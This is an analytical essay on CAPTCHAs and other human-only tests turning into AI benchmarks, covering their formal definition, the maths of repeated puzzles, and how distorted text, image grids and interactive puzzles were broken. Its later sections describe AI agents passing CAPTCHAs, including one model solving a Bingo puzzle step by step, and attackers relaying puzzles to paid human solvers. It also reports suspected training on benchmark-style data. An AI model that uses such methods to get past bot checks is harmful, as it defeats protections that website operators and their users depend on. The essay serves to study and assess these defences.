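# Tests meant to tell humans from machines: how they became AI benchmarks, and what that predicts

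## What human-only tests are and how they turn into benchmarks

A human-only test is designed so that most people pass it and current machines fail. The most familiar one is the CAPTCHA, the distorted word or grid of pictures that a website shows before it lets a visitor open an account. In the older Turing test, a judge converses in writing and tries to work out whether the other party is a machine. Other examples are software that tells human writing from machine writing, and visual puzzles that people solve without training but computers for years could not. AI developers went on to work on most of these tests, and machines now pass many of them.

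### Two conditions, one of them dated

Both conditions come from the computer scientists who introduced the CAPTCHA in 2000. In a paper from the early 2000s, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, described a program that sets and grades tests which most humans can pass and "current computer programs can't pass". (Their formal definition goes further and ties each test to an unsolved problem in AI.)

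Whether most people can read a warped word depends on eyesight and schooling, which change slowly. The answer also differs between groups, and von Ahn and colleagues mention colour-blind people, who may do badly on a test that relies on colour. The second condition, that machines can't read the word, depends on which machines exist at the time. Nobody can prove that no program will ever pass, because the human brain is, in a mechanistic sense, a program that already does. A designer can only offer evidence that a passing program is hard to write with current methods.

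A claim that machines fail a test can go badly out of date within months, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video-game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds such puzzles and runs contests on them, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model at the March launch scored 0.5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model scored 62.7% on the standard setup on 3 September and 99.9% on an adapted one that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November, also with an adapted setup.

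The human-machine gap is the difference between the human pass rate and the best machine pass rate on a test, and the human rate needs checking as much as the machine rate. *ARC-AGI-3* puts human success at 100%, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the makers' rule for the whole series as "easy for humans, hard for AI". But ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers would consider a game for the set if at least two of them finished it, though six or more finished many of the games. The 100% therefore means that at least some people can finish each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. A game that eight people in ten fail is not, strictly, easy for humans. The machine score also drops with every wasted move, so "100% against under 1%" does not compare two pass rates of the same kind. The gap in March was real and very large, but its exact size is hard to state.

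A human-only test is also different from an expert exam, which most people fail too. Examples of expert exams are MMLU, a large multiple-choice test on school and university subjects, and GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that leading models score above 90% on MMLU, that the best GPQA score rose by 48.9 percentage points in a single year, and that by 2026 Stanford University's AI Index rated such models at or above human level on PhD-level science questions. Yet in spring 2026 the leading models could do almost nothing with the ARC-AGI-3 games. Evidently, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Expert exams are also no use for keeping machines off a website, because nearly all visitors would fail and a good share of those who passed would now be machines.

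### Gate, yardstick and criterion

One and the same test can serve quite different purposes, and much confusion about whether a test has "fallen" comes from mixing them up.

A gate is a test whose result decides whether someone or something gets through. The need for one became obvious in November 1999, when the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Von Ahn and colleagues recount that students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT wrote their own the next day. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Free e-mail services had a more serious version of the problem, because programs were signing up for thousands of accounts every minute. Yahoo! responded by asking each new user to read a distorted word.

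A test used as a yardstick measures how far machines have come. The ARC-AGI series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between present AI and human-level ability. Its makers call that gap a moving target and release a new version as machines catch up. A gate is failing when machines begin to pass it, but a yardstick is still working as intended, at least until every good system scores near the top.

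The third use is as a criterion for whether machines think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden players and has to say which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when one player is a machine as when both are human. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it would lose. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Passing is therefore considerable evidence that a machine thinks, although failing shows little about whether it does.

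People still disagree about what passing such a test shows. After GPT-6 Astra's result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called success on ARC-AGI "great and impressive" but no proof of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the whole range of tasks people can. He expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He therefore accepts the score as a measurement, but not as a test of general intelligence. The disagreement doesn't matter to someone who uses a puzzle to keep programs off a website, because a program that solves it gets in regardless of what else it can do.

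### What "machine" means here

The voting programs of 1999 were short scripts, each written for one job. Today, the machine taking a human-only test is more often a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This lets it write, answer questions and work through problems in words. A multimodal model also handles images, sound or video, which matters for tests that rely on pictures. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to pursue a goal. It takes one step, checks the result and chooses the next, until it reaches the goal or stops trying.

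Developers train these systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system makes many attempts, a scoring rule rates each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A test that a computer can mark supplies such a scoring rule. Most human-only tests are marked by computer, since a website cannot employ a person to mark each visitor's answer.

### How a score becomes a target

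A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) gives a fuller definition in three parts: test data kept apart from the training data, a metric for the degree of success, and a community that adopts both as its shared way of comparing models. By this definition, a set of puzzles with an answer key becomes a benchmark when enough people agree to report their scores on it.

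Once they do, the score tends to become an optimization target, which means that developers or attackers try to raise it or that training procedures are designed to raise it. Human-only tests become optimization targets in two ways.

Attackers take one of these routes. They want what the test protects, such as votes or e-mail accounts, and have no interest in the test itself. They also choose when to attack and don't have to publish anything, so the public record may show a test being first broken later than it actually was.

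Researchers try to beat human-only tests for prestige and prizes. *ARC-AGI-3* records how the prizes grew. The first contest on the original ARC puzzles, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. The 2024 contest offered more than $1 million and drew 1,430 teams, and one entry scored 53.5% on the hidden tasks. The Decoder put the 2026 prize money at $2 million. ARC Prize also introduced extra mid-contest awards to "create incentives to push those ideas further". Hardware and models improved over the same years, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise in scores was due to the prize money.

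A single test can follow both routes. Von Ahn and colleagues built a gate, but they said that one of their main goals was to challenge AI researchers. They expected to gain either way, because websites could use the test to tell people from programs until it was broken, and breaking it would mean solving a useful problem in AI. Publishing a human-only test also invites researchers to work on it. Von Ahn and colleagues had noticed that most AI problems that are stated precisely and publicised are eventually solved, and they gave chess as an example.

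What happens next is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In *Beyond Targets*, Hamblin and Shuker (2020) write that "once a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure". In England, for example, the government set a target for general practitioners to see their patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair that local health bodies had in many cases responded by refusing to book any appointment more than 48 hours ahead (Bevan and Hood, 2006). The recorded waits met the target, but patients who wanted a later appointment could not book one in advance.

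People who quote the law often leave out Hamblin and Shuker's qualification that targets tend to bring real improvement, at least at first, as well as gaming. Benchmark scores also mix the two, which makes them hard to interpret. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles in the style of the test, solve them, check the answers by computer, and train on the reasoning that worked, potentially over millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two puzzle sets, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, while reasoning about one puzzle, used the number code that the ARC files assign to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but weaker evidence that anyone was aiming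 at the score. It also doesn't show how much of the score reflects a general skill at puzzles.

When a test is used as a benchmark, it matters a great deal whether the model has trained on many similar examples. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that benchmarking is "not about winning a contest but more about surveying a landscape", and a model trained this way can score well without having the broader ability the test is meant to measure. Such training hardly matters when the test is used to keep bots from opening accounts, because a narrow trick that works on only one kind of distorted word opens the account just as well as real reading does.

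### Shelf life

The shelf life of a test is the time from its first use until it no longer does the job it was built for. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) examined tests in which a program controls a robot arm, which are benchmarks but not human-only tests. It counted a test as used up once the best program could expect to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. By that rule, one group of tasks in SimplerEnv lasted 7 months and another lasted 21. The easier half of RoboTwin 2.0 had no shelf life, because an existing program already met the threshold when the test was released.

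How long a test lasts as a benchmark depends on the rule for deciding when it is no longer useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses saturation, which occurs when the best systems all score so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates them. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study showed saturation. The definition deliberately leaves out human performance, since two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other. A test can therefore remain useful for comparing models after it has stopped telling humans from machines.

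A test used as a gate can stop being useful sooner than either. A program that gets past a sign-up check one time in ten would have a low benchmark score, but if it makes a thousand attempts a minute and nothing else slows it down, it opens a hundred accounts a minute. Any comparison of how long tests last therefore needs to specify which job each test was doing when it stopped working.

The same reasoning applies beyond websites. A capability-gated safeguard is a protection, or a permission to proceed, that is justified only while an AI system cannot do some stated thing. Yahoo!'s distorted word was one, since it protected the sign-up page only while programs read such words badly. Akhtar and colleagues note that benchmarks already guide deployment decisions and inform regulation. A developer today might release a model without special protections against misuse in biology, reasoning that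 it did too poorly on a test of laboratory skills to help anyone dangerous. AI safety researchers call this kind of test a rule-out evaluation. The justification ends when a model acquires the skill, and the developer may not find out until the next round of testing.

Anyone who relies on such a safeguard would like to know in advance whether it will work for months or years. Human-only tests are the obvious place to look, because for decades people have built them, recorded their dates and watched machines pass them. Can we use the history of past tests to predict how long the next one will last?

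## The CAPTCHA: security based on an unsolved AI problem

The inventors of the CAPTCHA reasoned that a test should last as long as the AI problem underneath it stays unsolved, and they wrote this condition into their formal definition. We can use this definition to work out what a CAPTCHA guarantees, and how much better than machines people must be at the test for it to let people through and block machines.

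The idea of using a Turing test to control access to a website is older than the term CAPTCHA. Naor proposed it in *Verification of a human in the loop*, a manuscript that later writers date to 1996 or 1997. Before processing a request, the site would give the visitor a problem that is easy for people but that the best known programs fail on a fair share of instances. Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, lists Naor's requirements for such problems. A computer should be able to produce many of them along with their answers, and people should answer quickly and with few errors. Programs should often fail even if their developers know exactly how the site generates the problems. The test should also be short and fit in a small space on the screen.

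The search engine AltaVista built the first working system, to stop programs from automatically registering web pages, but its designers meant only to defeat the text-reading software then on sale. Von Ahn and colleagues supplied the concrete test and formal definition that Naor had not given, and published the theory in 2003 at Eurocrypt, a cryptography conference.

### The definition

Formally, a test V is a program that questions a person or another program and then accepts or rejects them. The success of a person or program over V is the probability that V accepts them.

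In the human half of the definition, a test V is (α, β)-human executable if at least a proportion α of people pass it with probability greater than β. If α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, at least 95% of people would each pass more than 90% of the time. Only an experiment on people can establish that a test meets this condition.

The machine half depends on a definition of a hard AI problem. A problem P consists of a set S of instances, a probability distribution D over them, and a function f that gives the right answers. For Yahoo!'s test, S is the set of distorted images the test can produce, D describes how often each one appears, and f gives the word in the image. A program is a (δ, τ)-solution if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and never takes longer than τ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ)-solution and "the AI community agrees it is hard to find such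 a solution".

V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and if, for some (δ, τ)-hard problem P and some program A, the following holds for every program B:

success of B over V > η ⟹ A^B is a (δ, τ)-solution to P

A^B stands for A with B built in as a component. Cryptographers call an argument of this form a reduction. It shows that anyone who gets a machine to pass the test more often than η can also, with some extra programming, solve a problem experts consider hard. It does not show that machines fail the test.

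For Yahoo!'s distorted words the extra programming is trivial, because passing the test and solving the problem are the same thing. A test called MATCHA shows more of the machinery. It presents a picture next to a distorted picture and asks whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. The underlying problem is to take a distorted picture and find its original in a collection. Given a program B that passes MATCHA, A runs B on the distorted picture paired with every original in turn, keeps the originals that B calls a match, and picks one of those at random. Von Ahn and colleagues proved that if the collection holds N pictures, A finds the right one with probability at least

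η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

With 1,000 pictures, a program that passes MATCHA 99% of the time has a guaranteed success rate of 4.7% on the underlying problem, well above the 0.1% from blind guessing. For a program that passes 90% of the time, the guaranteed rate is under 0.5%. A program can therefore do quite well on MATCHA while the theorem guarantees only a very poor solution to the underlying problem.

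The definition also assumes that an attacker knows everything about the test except the random choices in each round. Von Ahn and colleagues describe a test that takes paragraphs from a large secret book, mixes them with machine-generated ones, and asks whether each makes sense. The test might work, but it isn't a CAPTCHA, because anyone who got hold of the book could pass without advancing AI. In *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*, von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004) apply the same rule to one of their own designs, which shows six photographs of the same kind of object and asks what they are. The collection of labelled photographs has to be public, so a program could look them up. The test is a CAPTCHA only if it randomly distorts the photographs before showing them.

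### Hardness by agreement

The definition's weak point is the word "hard", which Yampolskiy observes rests on a "democratic consensus" in which a problem counts as hard if researchers call it hard. Von Ahn and colleagues had already argued that cryptographers do much the same. Nobody has proved that factoring a 1,024-bit number is infeasible, but cryptographers assume so because the people who work on factoring agree that they can't do it with current methods and computers.

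This is a fair reply, but the two agreements rest on different evidence. Mathematicians had worked on factoring for a long time. Von Ahn and colleagues admitted that nobody had yet precisely stated and published specific versions of their image problems as challenges, so there was "no way to tell if they will withstand the test of time". Agreement that a problem is hard means little if few people have tried to solve it. Such agreement also covers only the programs that researchers know about, not those that attackers keep secret.

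A deeper difference is that we already know a fast method for solving a CAPTCHA exists, because people have to be able to pass within seconds, whereas there may be no fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. So no one can prove that machines must fail a CAPTCHA, and researchers who look for a fast method know that there is one.

Von Ahn and colleagues expected the problems to be solved eventually. They remarked that most AI problems are solved once someone states and publicises them, and wrote that many AI researchers expect this of all hard AI problems. Their definition requires designers to state the problem precisely and publish it. This requirement lets designers make the security claim honestly, but it is also likely to shorten the test's life. One remark and the example of chess are not enough to establish a general law, and neither indicates when a problem will be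 solved.

One early CAPTCHA, Bongo, was based on the pattern puzzles of Mikhail Bongard. It shows two groups of shapes that differ in some way, such as line thickness, and asks which group a new shape belongs to. By 2003, as its creators reported, programs solved Bongard's puzzles more reliably than people. Their 2004 article still lists Bongo as an example of a CAPTCHA.

### Who wins when a CAPTCHA breaks

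The "win-win situation" that von Ahn and colleagues promised, with a gain either way, depends on several assumptions that may not all be true together.

The underlying problem has to be useful, as von Ahn and colleagues explicitly required. They had a reasonable case that their own problems met this condition. A program that can see through distortions could tell a museum curator which painting a photograph shows, or help a copyright owner find altered copies of a song. Factoring, by contrast, is useful mainly for breaking codes. Some later designers choose puzzles for other reasons. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) looks for tasks that are "trivial for human intuition" but laborious for AI agents, which tend to plan too much. A program that overcomes that weakness may be a better agent in general, or it may have learned a trick for one family of puzzles, and the test is not designed to distinguish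 between the two.

The break also has to be a real solution. The formal definition guarantees only a narrow one, because the problem P includes the distribution D. A program that reads only the distortions Yahoo! used fully solves P. When Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that passed Yahoo!'s test about 80% of the time, they said it was significant progress in reading text generally. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed this, but conceded that they had no proof that a program which passes can read text with other distortions. They could only urge researchers to "strive for solutions that generalize", which an attacker who just wants e-mail accounts has no reason to do.

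Many attackers get past CAPTCHAs without solving the AI problem. *Making Defeating CAPTCHAs Harder for Bots* (2017) describes programs that trick a badly built website into registering the puzzle as solved. It also describes attackers who display one site's puzzle on another site, where people solve it for a program, sometimes without knowing it. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021), a survey of 77 CAPTCHA schemes, also found that some published attacks exploit design flaws instead. CAPTCHA-solving services charge ten cents or less per puzzle, according to *CAPTCHAs*, a chapter in the textbook for CS 161, a university security course. In all these cases the website loses its protection and AI research gains nothing, an outcome the win-win argument leaves out.

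Even when breaking a CAPTCHA produces a real and useful solution to the AI problem, it is usually AI researchers who benefit, by getting a better method of reading text, while the website and its users get the spam. Von Ahn and colleagues had a good argument that the loss is limited. A CAPTCHA only has to work while a visitor answers it, so a program written next year can't compromise the tests people passed this year. Once such a program appears, the site can switch to another problem. An encrypted message, by contrast, often has to stay secret for years, and someone who records it today can decrypt it when a better method appears.

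That argument suits an online poll or a sign-up page. It is weaker where one intrusion does lasting harm. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* calls even a 50% machine pass rate "a critical failure", since an agent that gets in once can reach sensitive data. The argument also depends on the site noticing the break soon and having another problem ready that is hard for machines, easy for people, and simple for a computer to generate with answers. Each replacement may shut out more people. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) points out that some tasks that might be hard for AI are unsuitable for young, elderly or disabled people. Von Ahn, Blum and Langford had already noted that sound puzzles help blind users but leave out people who can neither see nor hear well.

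The win-win argument therefore works for a fairly narrow case, in which a researcher openly uses a general method to break a test of a useful skill, and the website can change its test before much damage is done. Mori and Malik's work comes close to this case, but a spammer hiring people to solve puzzles is very far from it.

### Repeating the test

Von Ahn and colleagues showed that even when machines have improved at a test, a site can widen any remaining human advantage, however small, by repeating the test. If a program passes 10% of the time, requiring it to pass twice in a row lowers its chances to 1%.

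Requiring several correct answers in a row also makes people fail more often. Someone who passes 90% of puzzles passes two in a row only 81% of the time, and ten in a row about 35% of the time. Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets note in *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* that many humans, "including us", fail a fair share of CAPTCHAs. The remedy is to set many puzzles and admit anyone who reaches a pass mark between the human and machine success rates.

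How many puzzles does this take? Let β now be the rate at which people pass a single puzzle, η the rate for the best program, and Δ = β − η the gap. The site sets n puzzles and puts the pass mark halfway between the two rates. To be turned away, a person has to score at least Δ/2 below the human average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−nΔ²/2). The same limit holds for a program scoring Δ/2 above its own average and getting in. If the site will tolerate an error rate of ε in each direction, it is enough to set

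n = 2 ln(1/ε) / Δ²

puzzles. The important part is the square. Halving the gap quadruples the number of puzzles, whereas cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% only raises the number by a factor of 2.3.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so a site can often manage with fewer puzzles. The table gives the number from the formula for an error rate of 5%, alongside the number from a direct calculation that assumes people pass 93% of single puzzles and the site chooses the best pass mark.

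| Gap Δ | Program's pass rate, if people pass 93% | Puzzles by Hoeffding's bound | Puzzles needed at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 40% | 22 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 63% | 67 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 83% | 600 | over 100 |
| 0.03 | 90% | about 6,700 | over 900 |

Baignères, Sepehrdad and Vaudenay (2010), in *Distinguishing Distributions Using Chernoff Information*, made a similar direct calculation for people who pass 90% of the time and programs that pass 33%. If the site sets seven puzzles and admits those who solve more than four, the two error rates add up to 6.9%. (Their text speaks of solving four out of seven, but their formula requires at least five, and with four the total would be about 17%.)

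These figures assume the site sets the puzzles one after another. Baignères and colleagues proved that a program then gains almost nothing by adapting its answers to earlier rounds. Puzzles set all at once on one page are harder to analyse. Impagliazzo and colleagues gave the first proof that a pass mark widens the gap there too, but their guarantee is too loose for practical use. At pass rates of 90% and 33%, it gives no useful limit on the error for 100 puzzles, and it takes about 5,000 to lower the limit to 1.9%.

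If each puzzle takes ten seconds, eight take 80 seconds, which is already a lot to ask of someone who wants an e-mail account, and nine hundred take two and a half hours. In both columns of the table, then, a CAPTCHA becomes unusable well before machines can solve the puzzles as well as people do.

An ordinary website reaches the limit much sooner. Suppose a site asks for three puzzles and admits anyone who solves at least two. People who pass 93% of single puzzles get in nearly 99% of the time. But a program that solves only 14% of single puzzles gets in more than 5% of the time, even though the gap between the human and program success rates on single puzzles is still 0.79.

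Allowing retries makes a CAPTCHA much easier for a program to pass. *Robot Visions* (2026) estimates that a program that passes 43.5% of single challenges gets in about 94% of the time if it has five independent attempts and needs only one success. Sites allow retries to help people who misread a puzzle, but retries help programs more, because most people pass on the first attempt.

Repetition also disadvantages people who find the puzzles difficult. The theorem by von Ahn and colleagues guarantees a higher pass rate only for the share α of people who were already good at the test. Someone who solves half of all puzzles would pass a single-puzzle test half the time, but would pass only 14% of the time if they had to solve six out of eight, as in the first row of the table. *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019) names age, language and education as factors that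 make CAPTCHAs hard for people, so some groups will be rejected more often than others.

### Why a longer key has no counterpart

Von Ahn and colleagues loosely compared repetition to a longer key in cryptography. If attackers learn to factor 1,024-bit numbers, users can move to 2,048-bit numbers. Users hardly notice the extra work for their computers, while the attacker's work grows enormously. A longer key restores the earlier level of security against faster machines and modest improvements in known methods, but it doesn't help against every new method. Von Ahn and colleagues mention the possibility of a quantum computer as a reason to doubt that factoring will remain hard.

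Requiring more CAPTCHA puzzles burdens people more than programs, which can do a hundred without getting tired or giving up. Making each puzzle harder has a similar drawback, since stronger distortion stops people from reading it too. *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* says the main difficulty in using CAPTCHAs is finding puzzles hard enough to resist machine learning but easy enough for people to solve.

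Adding more puzzles cannot separate people from programs if both pass at the same rate. Once programs pass more often than people, a longer test with a pass mark between the two rates identifies the programs. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) uses this reversal to let a site check that its visitor is a capable AI agent, by setting tasks that AI systems handle readily but people cannot finish in the time allowed.

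## How successive kinds of CAPTCHA were solved

CAPTCHA designers have used three main kinds of puzzle, roughly in this order: distorted words, grids of photographs, and small interactive games. Each time researchers published a program that passed, designers switched to testing an ability that machines still lacked. By early 2026 the best models could solve many of the games too, but designers could still invent new ones that those models failed almost every time.

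### Distorted text

Distorted-text tests rely on people's ability to recognize letters despite warping and clutter. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik's program at first passed Yahoo!'s test, which showed a single word, about 80% of the time. Their paper *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003) reports 92% on that test and 33% on Gimpy, a harder test that overlapped several words and required the visitor to name three. The program compared shapes in the picture with the shapes of letters and words, and it benefited because both tests drew on a list of only a few hundred words.

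Designers responded by using random strings of letters. In 2005, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft found that programs could already read single distorted letters at least as well as people. Programs were still bad at finding where one letter stopped and the next began, so designers began running letters into each other or drawing lines across them.

Text CAPTCHAs protected some websites much better than others. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) tried one program on the tests of 15 popular sites. They counted a test as broken if the program passed at least 1% of the time, because an attacker can make thousands of attempts for almost nothing. By that standard, the program broke 13 of the tests, and it passed five of those at least half the time. It failed on the other two, Google's own test and reCAPTCHA, a free service that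 many sites used.

The two remaining CAPTCHAs lasted about two more years. In late 2013 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google described a neural network, a program that learns from examples, for reading house numbers in Street View photographs. It read a whole number without first cutting it into digits, so crowding the characters together no longer gave much protection. On the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text it was right 99.8% of the time.

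A year later, Google replaced the text with a box labelled "I'm not a robot". Software estimated from visitors' behaviour whether they were human, and only visitors whose behaviour was inconclusive had to solve a puzzle, which now often used a set of photographs.

### How reCAPTCHA turned answers into labels

Luis von Ahn, one of the inventors of the CAPTCHA, started reCAPTCHA in 2007 to make use of the time people spent on these tests. Libraries were scanning old books, and the software that turned the scans into text kept misreading faded or smudged words. Those words were therefore known to be hard for machines, but people could usually read them.

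Nobody had the right answers for these words, so a website couldn't check what visitors typed. Von Ahn and his co-workers solved this by showing each visitor two words. One had a known answer, and two text-reading programs had read the other differently. The visitor couldn't tell which was which. If they typed the known word correctly, the site let them in, and the service counted their reading of the other word as one vote. Each program's reading counted as half a vote. A reading that reached 2.5 votes became the accepted answer, and the service could then use that word to check later visitors.

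*reCAPTCHA* (2008) reported that its method transcribed 99.1% of words correctly, against 83.5% for standard text-recognition software, and that users had deciphered about 440 million words in the first year. Google bought the reCAPTCHA service in 2009 and later had users read house numbers and pick out objects in photographs.

Most image-recognition programs learn from labelled data, which consists of examples with the correct answers attached. A CAPTCHA that funds itself by collecting labels therefore erodes the human advantage it depends on. The most valuable labels are for pictures that machines get wrong, and training a machine on those labels teaches it to get those pictures right.

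Goodfellow and colleagues used computer-generated distorted text whose makers already had the answers, so it would be wrong to conclude that users' answers broke the text test. Anyone who can generate puzzles with answers can generate training data without any input from visitors. This applies to nearly all CAPTCHAs, since a computer has to be able to generate and mark them easily.

### Image grids

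Photo-grid CAPTCHAs require visitors to recognise everyday objects from any angle and in any light. An early version, Asirra, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2007, showed 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked the visitor to pick out all the cats. Within a year or so, Philippe Golle had a program that classified all 12 correctly about 10% of the time. Bursztein and colleagues would later count a test as broken if a program could solve it 1% of the time.

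Google's grids of street scenes, which followed the checkbox of 2014, are the best-known kind of CAPTCHA. In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis passed about 70% of Google's image challenges. By the standard that Bursztein and colleagues used, the grids had therefore failed within about two years. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), by Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, confirmed this and is the paper usually cited for the grids' defeat. It reported a 100% success rate with a standard object-recognition program.

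The 100% means that the program always got through eventually, not that it solved every grid at the first attempt, because Google often gives a visitor another grid after a wrong or doubtful answer. Plesner and colleagues found no significant difference between the number of grids that people and their program had to solve. They also found that Google's decision depended heavily on the visitor's cookies and browsing history, so the photographs were by then only part of how Google kept bots out.

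### Interactive puzzles

The next designers assumed that recognition tasks could no longer stop programs, so they looked for puzzles that also required some reasoning and interaction. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* cites Arkose Labs, a security company whose puzzles had visitors rotate an object or match icons. A program that only labels pictures can't solve these puzzles, because they also require understanding the instruction and moving things on the page.

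Multimodal agents can attempt both. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), Luo and colleagues collected 20 types of modern puzzle and gave them to people and to agents working in a web browser. People passed 93.3% of the time, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, passed 40%. That gap of 53 percentage points was already far too small for a website that sets one puzzle and allows retries.

By February 2026 much of this gap had closed. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, partly by the same researchers, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both solved every instance of an older puzzle that involves selecting an animal. On Bingo, where visitors swap two cells of a grid to complete a line, leading models passed 80 to 90% of the time. Several designs that agents had found difficult in 2025 therefore no longer kept them out, although these rates are for individual puzzle types and can't be compared directly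 with the previous year's 40% average.

How one agent solved Bingo helps explain why. Claude Opus 4.5 took a screenshot, wrote the grid out as rows of text, searched the possible swaps until it found one that completed a line, clicked the two cells and submitted. Each step was short, and the agent could check it before going on. The puzzle was meant to combine seeing, reasoning and acting, but an agent that sees accurately can turn it into a small search problem, which computers are good at solving.

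### Puzzles designed against agents

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* therefore introduced 27 new families of puzzle that were meant to be impossible for agents to break up in this way. In one, the visitor has to recognise a shape that is visible only when it moves, so no single screenshot contains the answer. Others involve counting holes, mentally folding a box, or dragging jigsaw pieces into place.

On these CAPTCHAs, people passed 98.8% of the time and took 31 seconds on average. The best of six models, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 5.9%. Raising Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning effort in stages from minimal to high increased its pass rate only from 0.6% to 3.2%. The failures were often basic. In one jigsaw puzzle, the agent looked at the right part of the page but clicked submit at its sixth step without ever dragging a piece.

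The gap is real, but the way the designers chose the puzzles makes it look more general than it is. They first tested each candidate family of puzzles on Gemini 3 Flash and kept it only if the model passed less than 30% of the time and people passed more than 90%. Puzzles selected this way will show a large gap for that model, and probably for similar ones, even if machines can now easily solve most puzzles that people find easy. The result shows that designers could still find puzzles that are easy for people and hard for the model, but not how hard they had to look.

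The security claim is weaker than the pass rates suggest. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* argues that attacks would be "financially ruinous" because the GPT-5.2 run cost about $3,122. GPT-5.2's scores on the individual families are all multiples of 20%, which fits five attempts at each family and eight passes in all, or roughly $390 a pass. But Gemini 3 Flash cost $6.50 for the whole evaluation, and its published rates fit 14 passes in 519 attempts, or less than 50 cents a pass. The cheaper model would be a poor way to open a million accounts, but the cost would not be ruinous. Five of the six models also passed more than 1% of the time, so by the 2011 standard the new families were already broken at publication.

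That standard assumed fast attempts, and the new puzzles are better protected in this respect because some of the high-reasoning models needed between 16 and 77 minutes for a single complex puzzle. A two-minute limit on a website would stop those attempts, and most people would hardly notice it. How long this protection lasts depends on how fast models become and how well they interpret images.

We can't infer much from these figures about the models of late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and has since replaced it several times. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also require a player to act on a screen and learn from what happens, rose steeply within six months of the games' launch. Setting up a website assuming that the 5.9% still holds would be unwise.

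### Checking how the visitor solved it

A puzzle can also be hard to pass because the site checks more than the answer. *Humanity's Last Line of Verification* (HLL), a benchmark published in June 2026 by Song, Su and colleagues, tested eight models on ten families of puzzle under several conditions. The families included typing distorted text, aligning a slider, clicking icons in a given order and restoring a scrambled picture.

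In the simplest condition, the page contained only the puzzle. The second added irrelevant or misleading content around it. The third used harder variants of five of the puzzle families. The last covered eight families and accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags also matched the way the puzzle was supposed to be solved. For instance, the site checked whether the visitor had actually handled the pieces and whether each change on the board was a legal move.

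The harder variants and the process check each cover only some of the families, so the table compares each with the same model's ordinary result on the same families. The baselines for the harder variants are averages of the published rates.

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder variants (ordinary result) | Process checked (ordinary result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% (97.8%) | 23.8% (88.0%) |
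| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% (73.7%) | 45.0% (71.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% (79.2%) | 26.3% (65.8%) |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% (47.0%) | 11.3% (51.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% (32.6%) | 5.0% (29.6%) |

The other three models averaged between 9.4% and 20.2% on clean pages. Distorted text was the easiest kind of CAPTCHA, and four of the five models in the table read all of it correctly. Even Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 55.5% on clicking icons in the right order.

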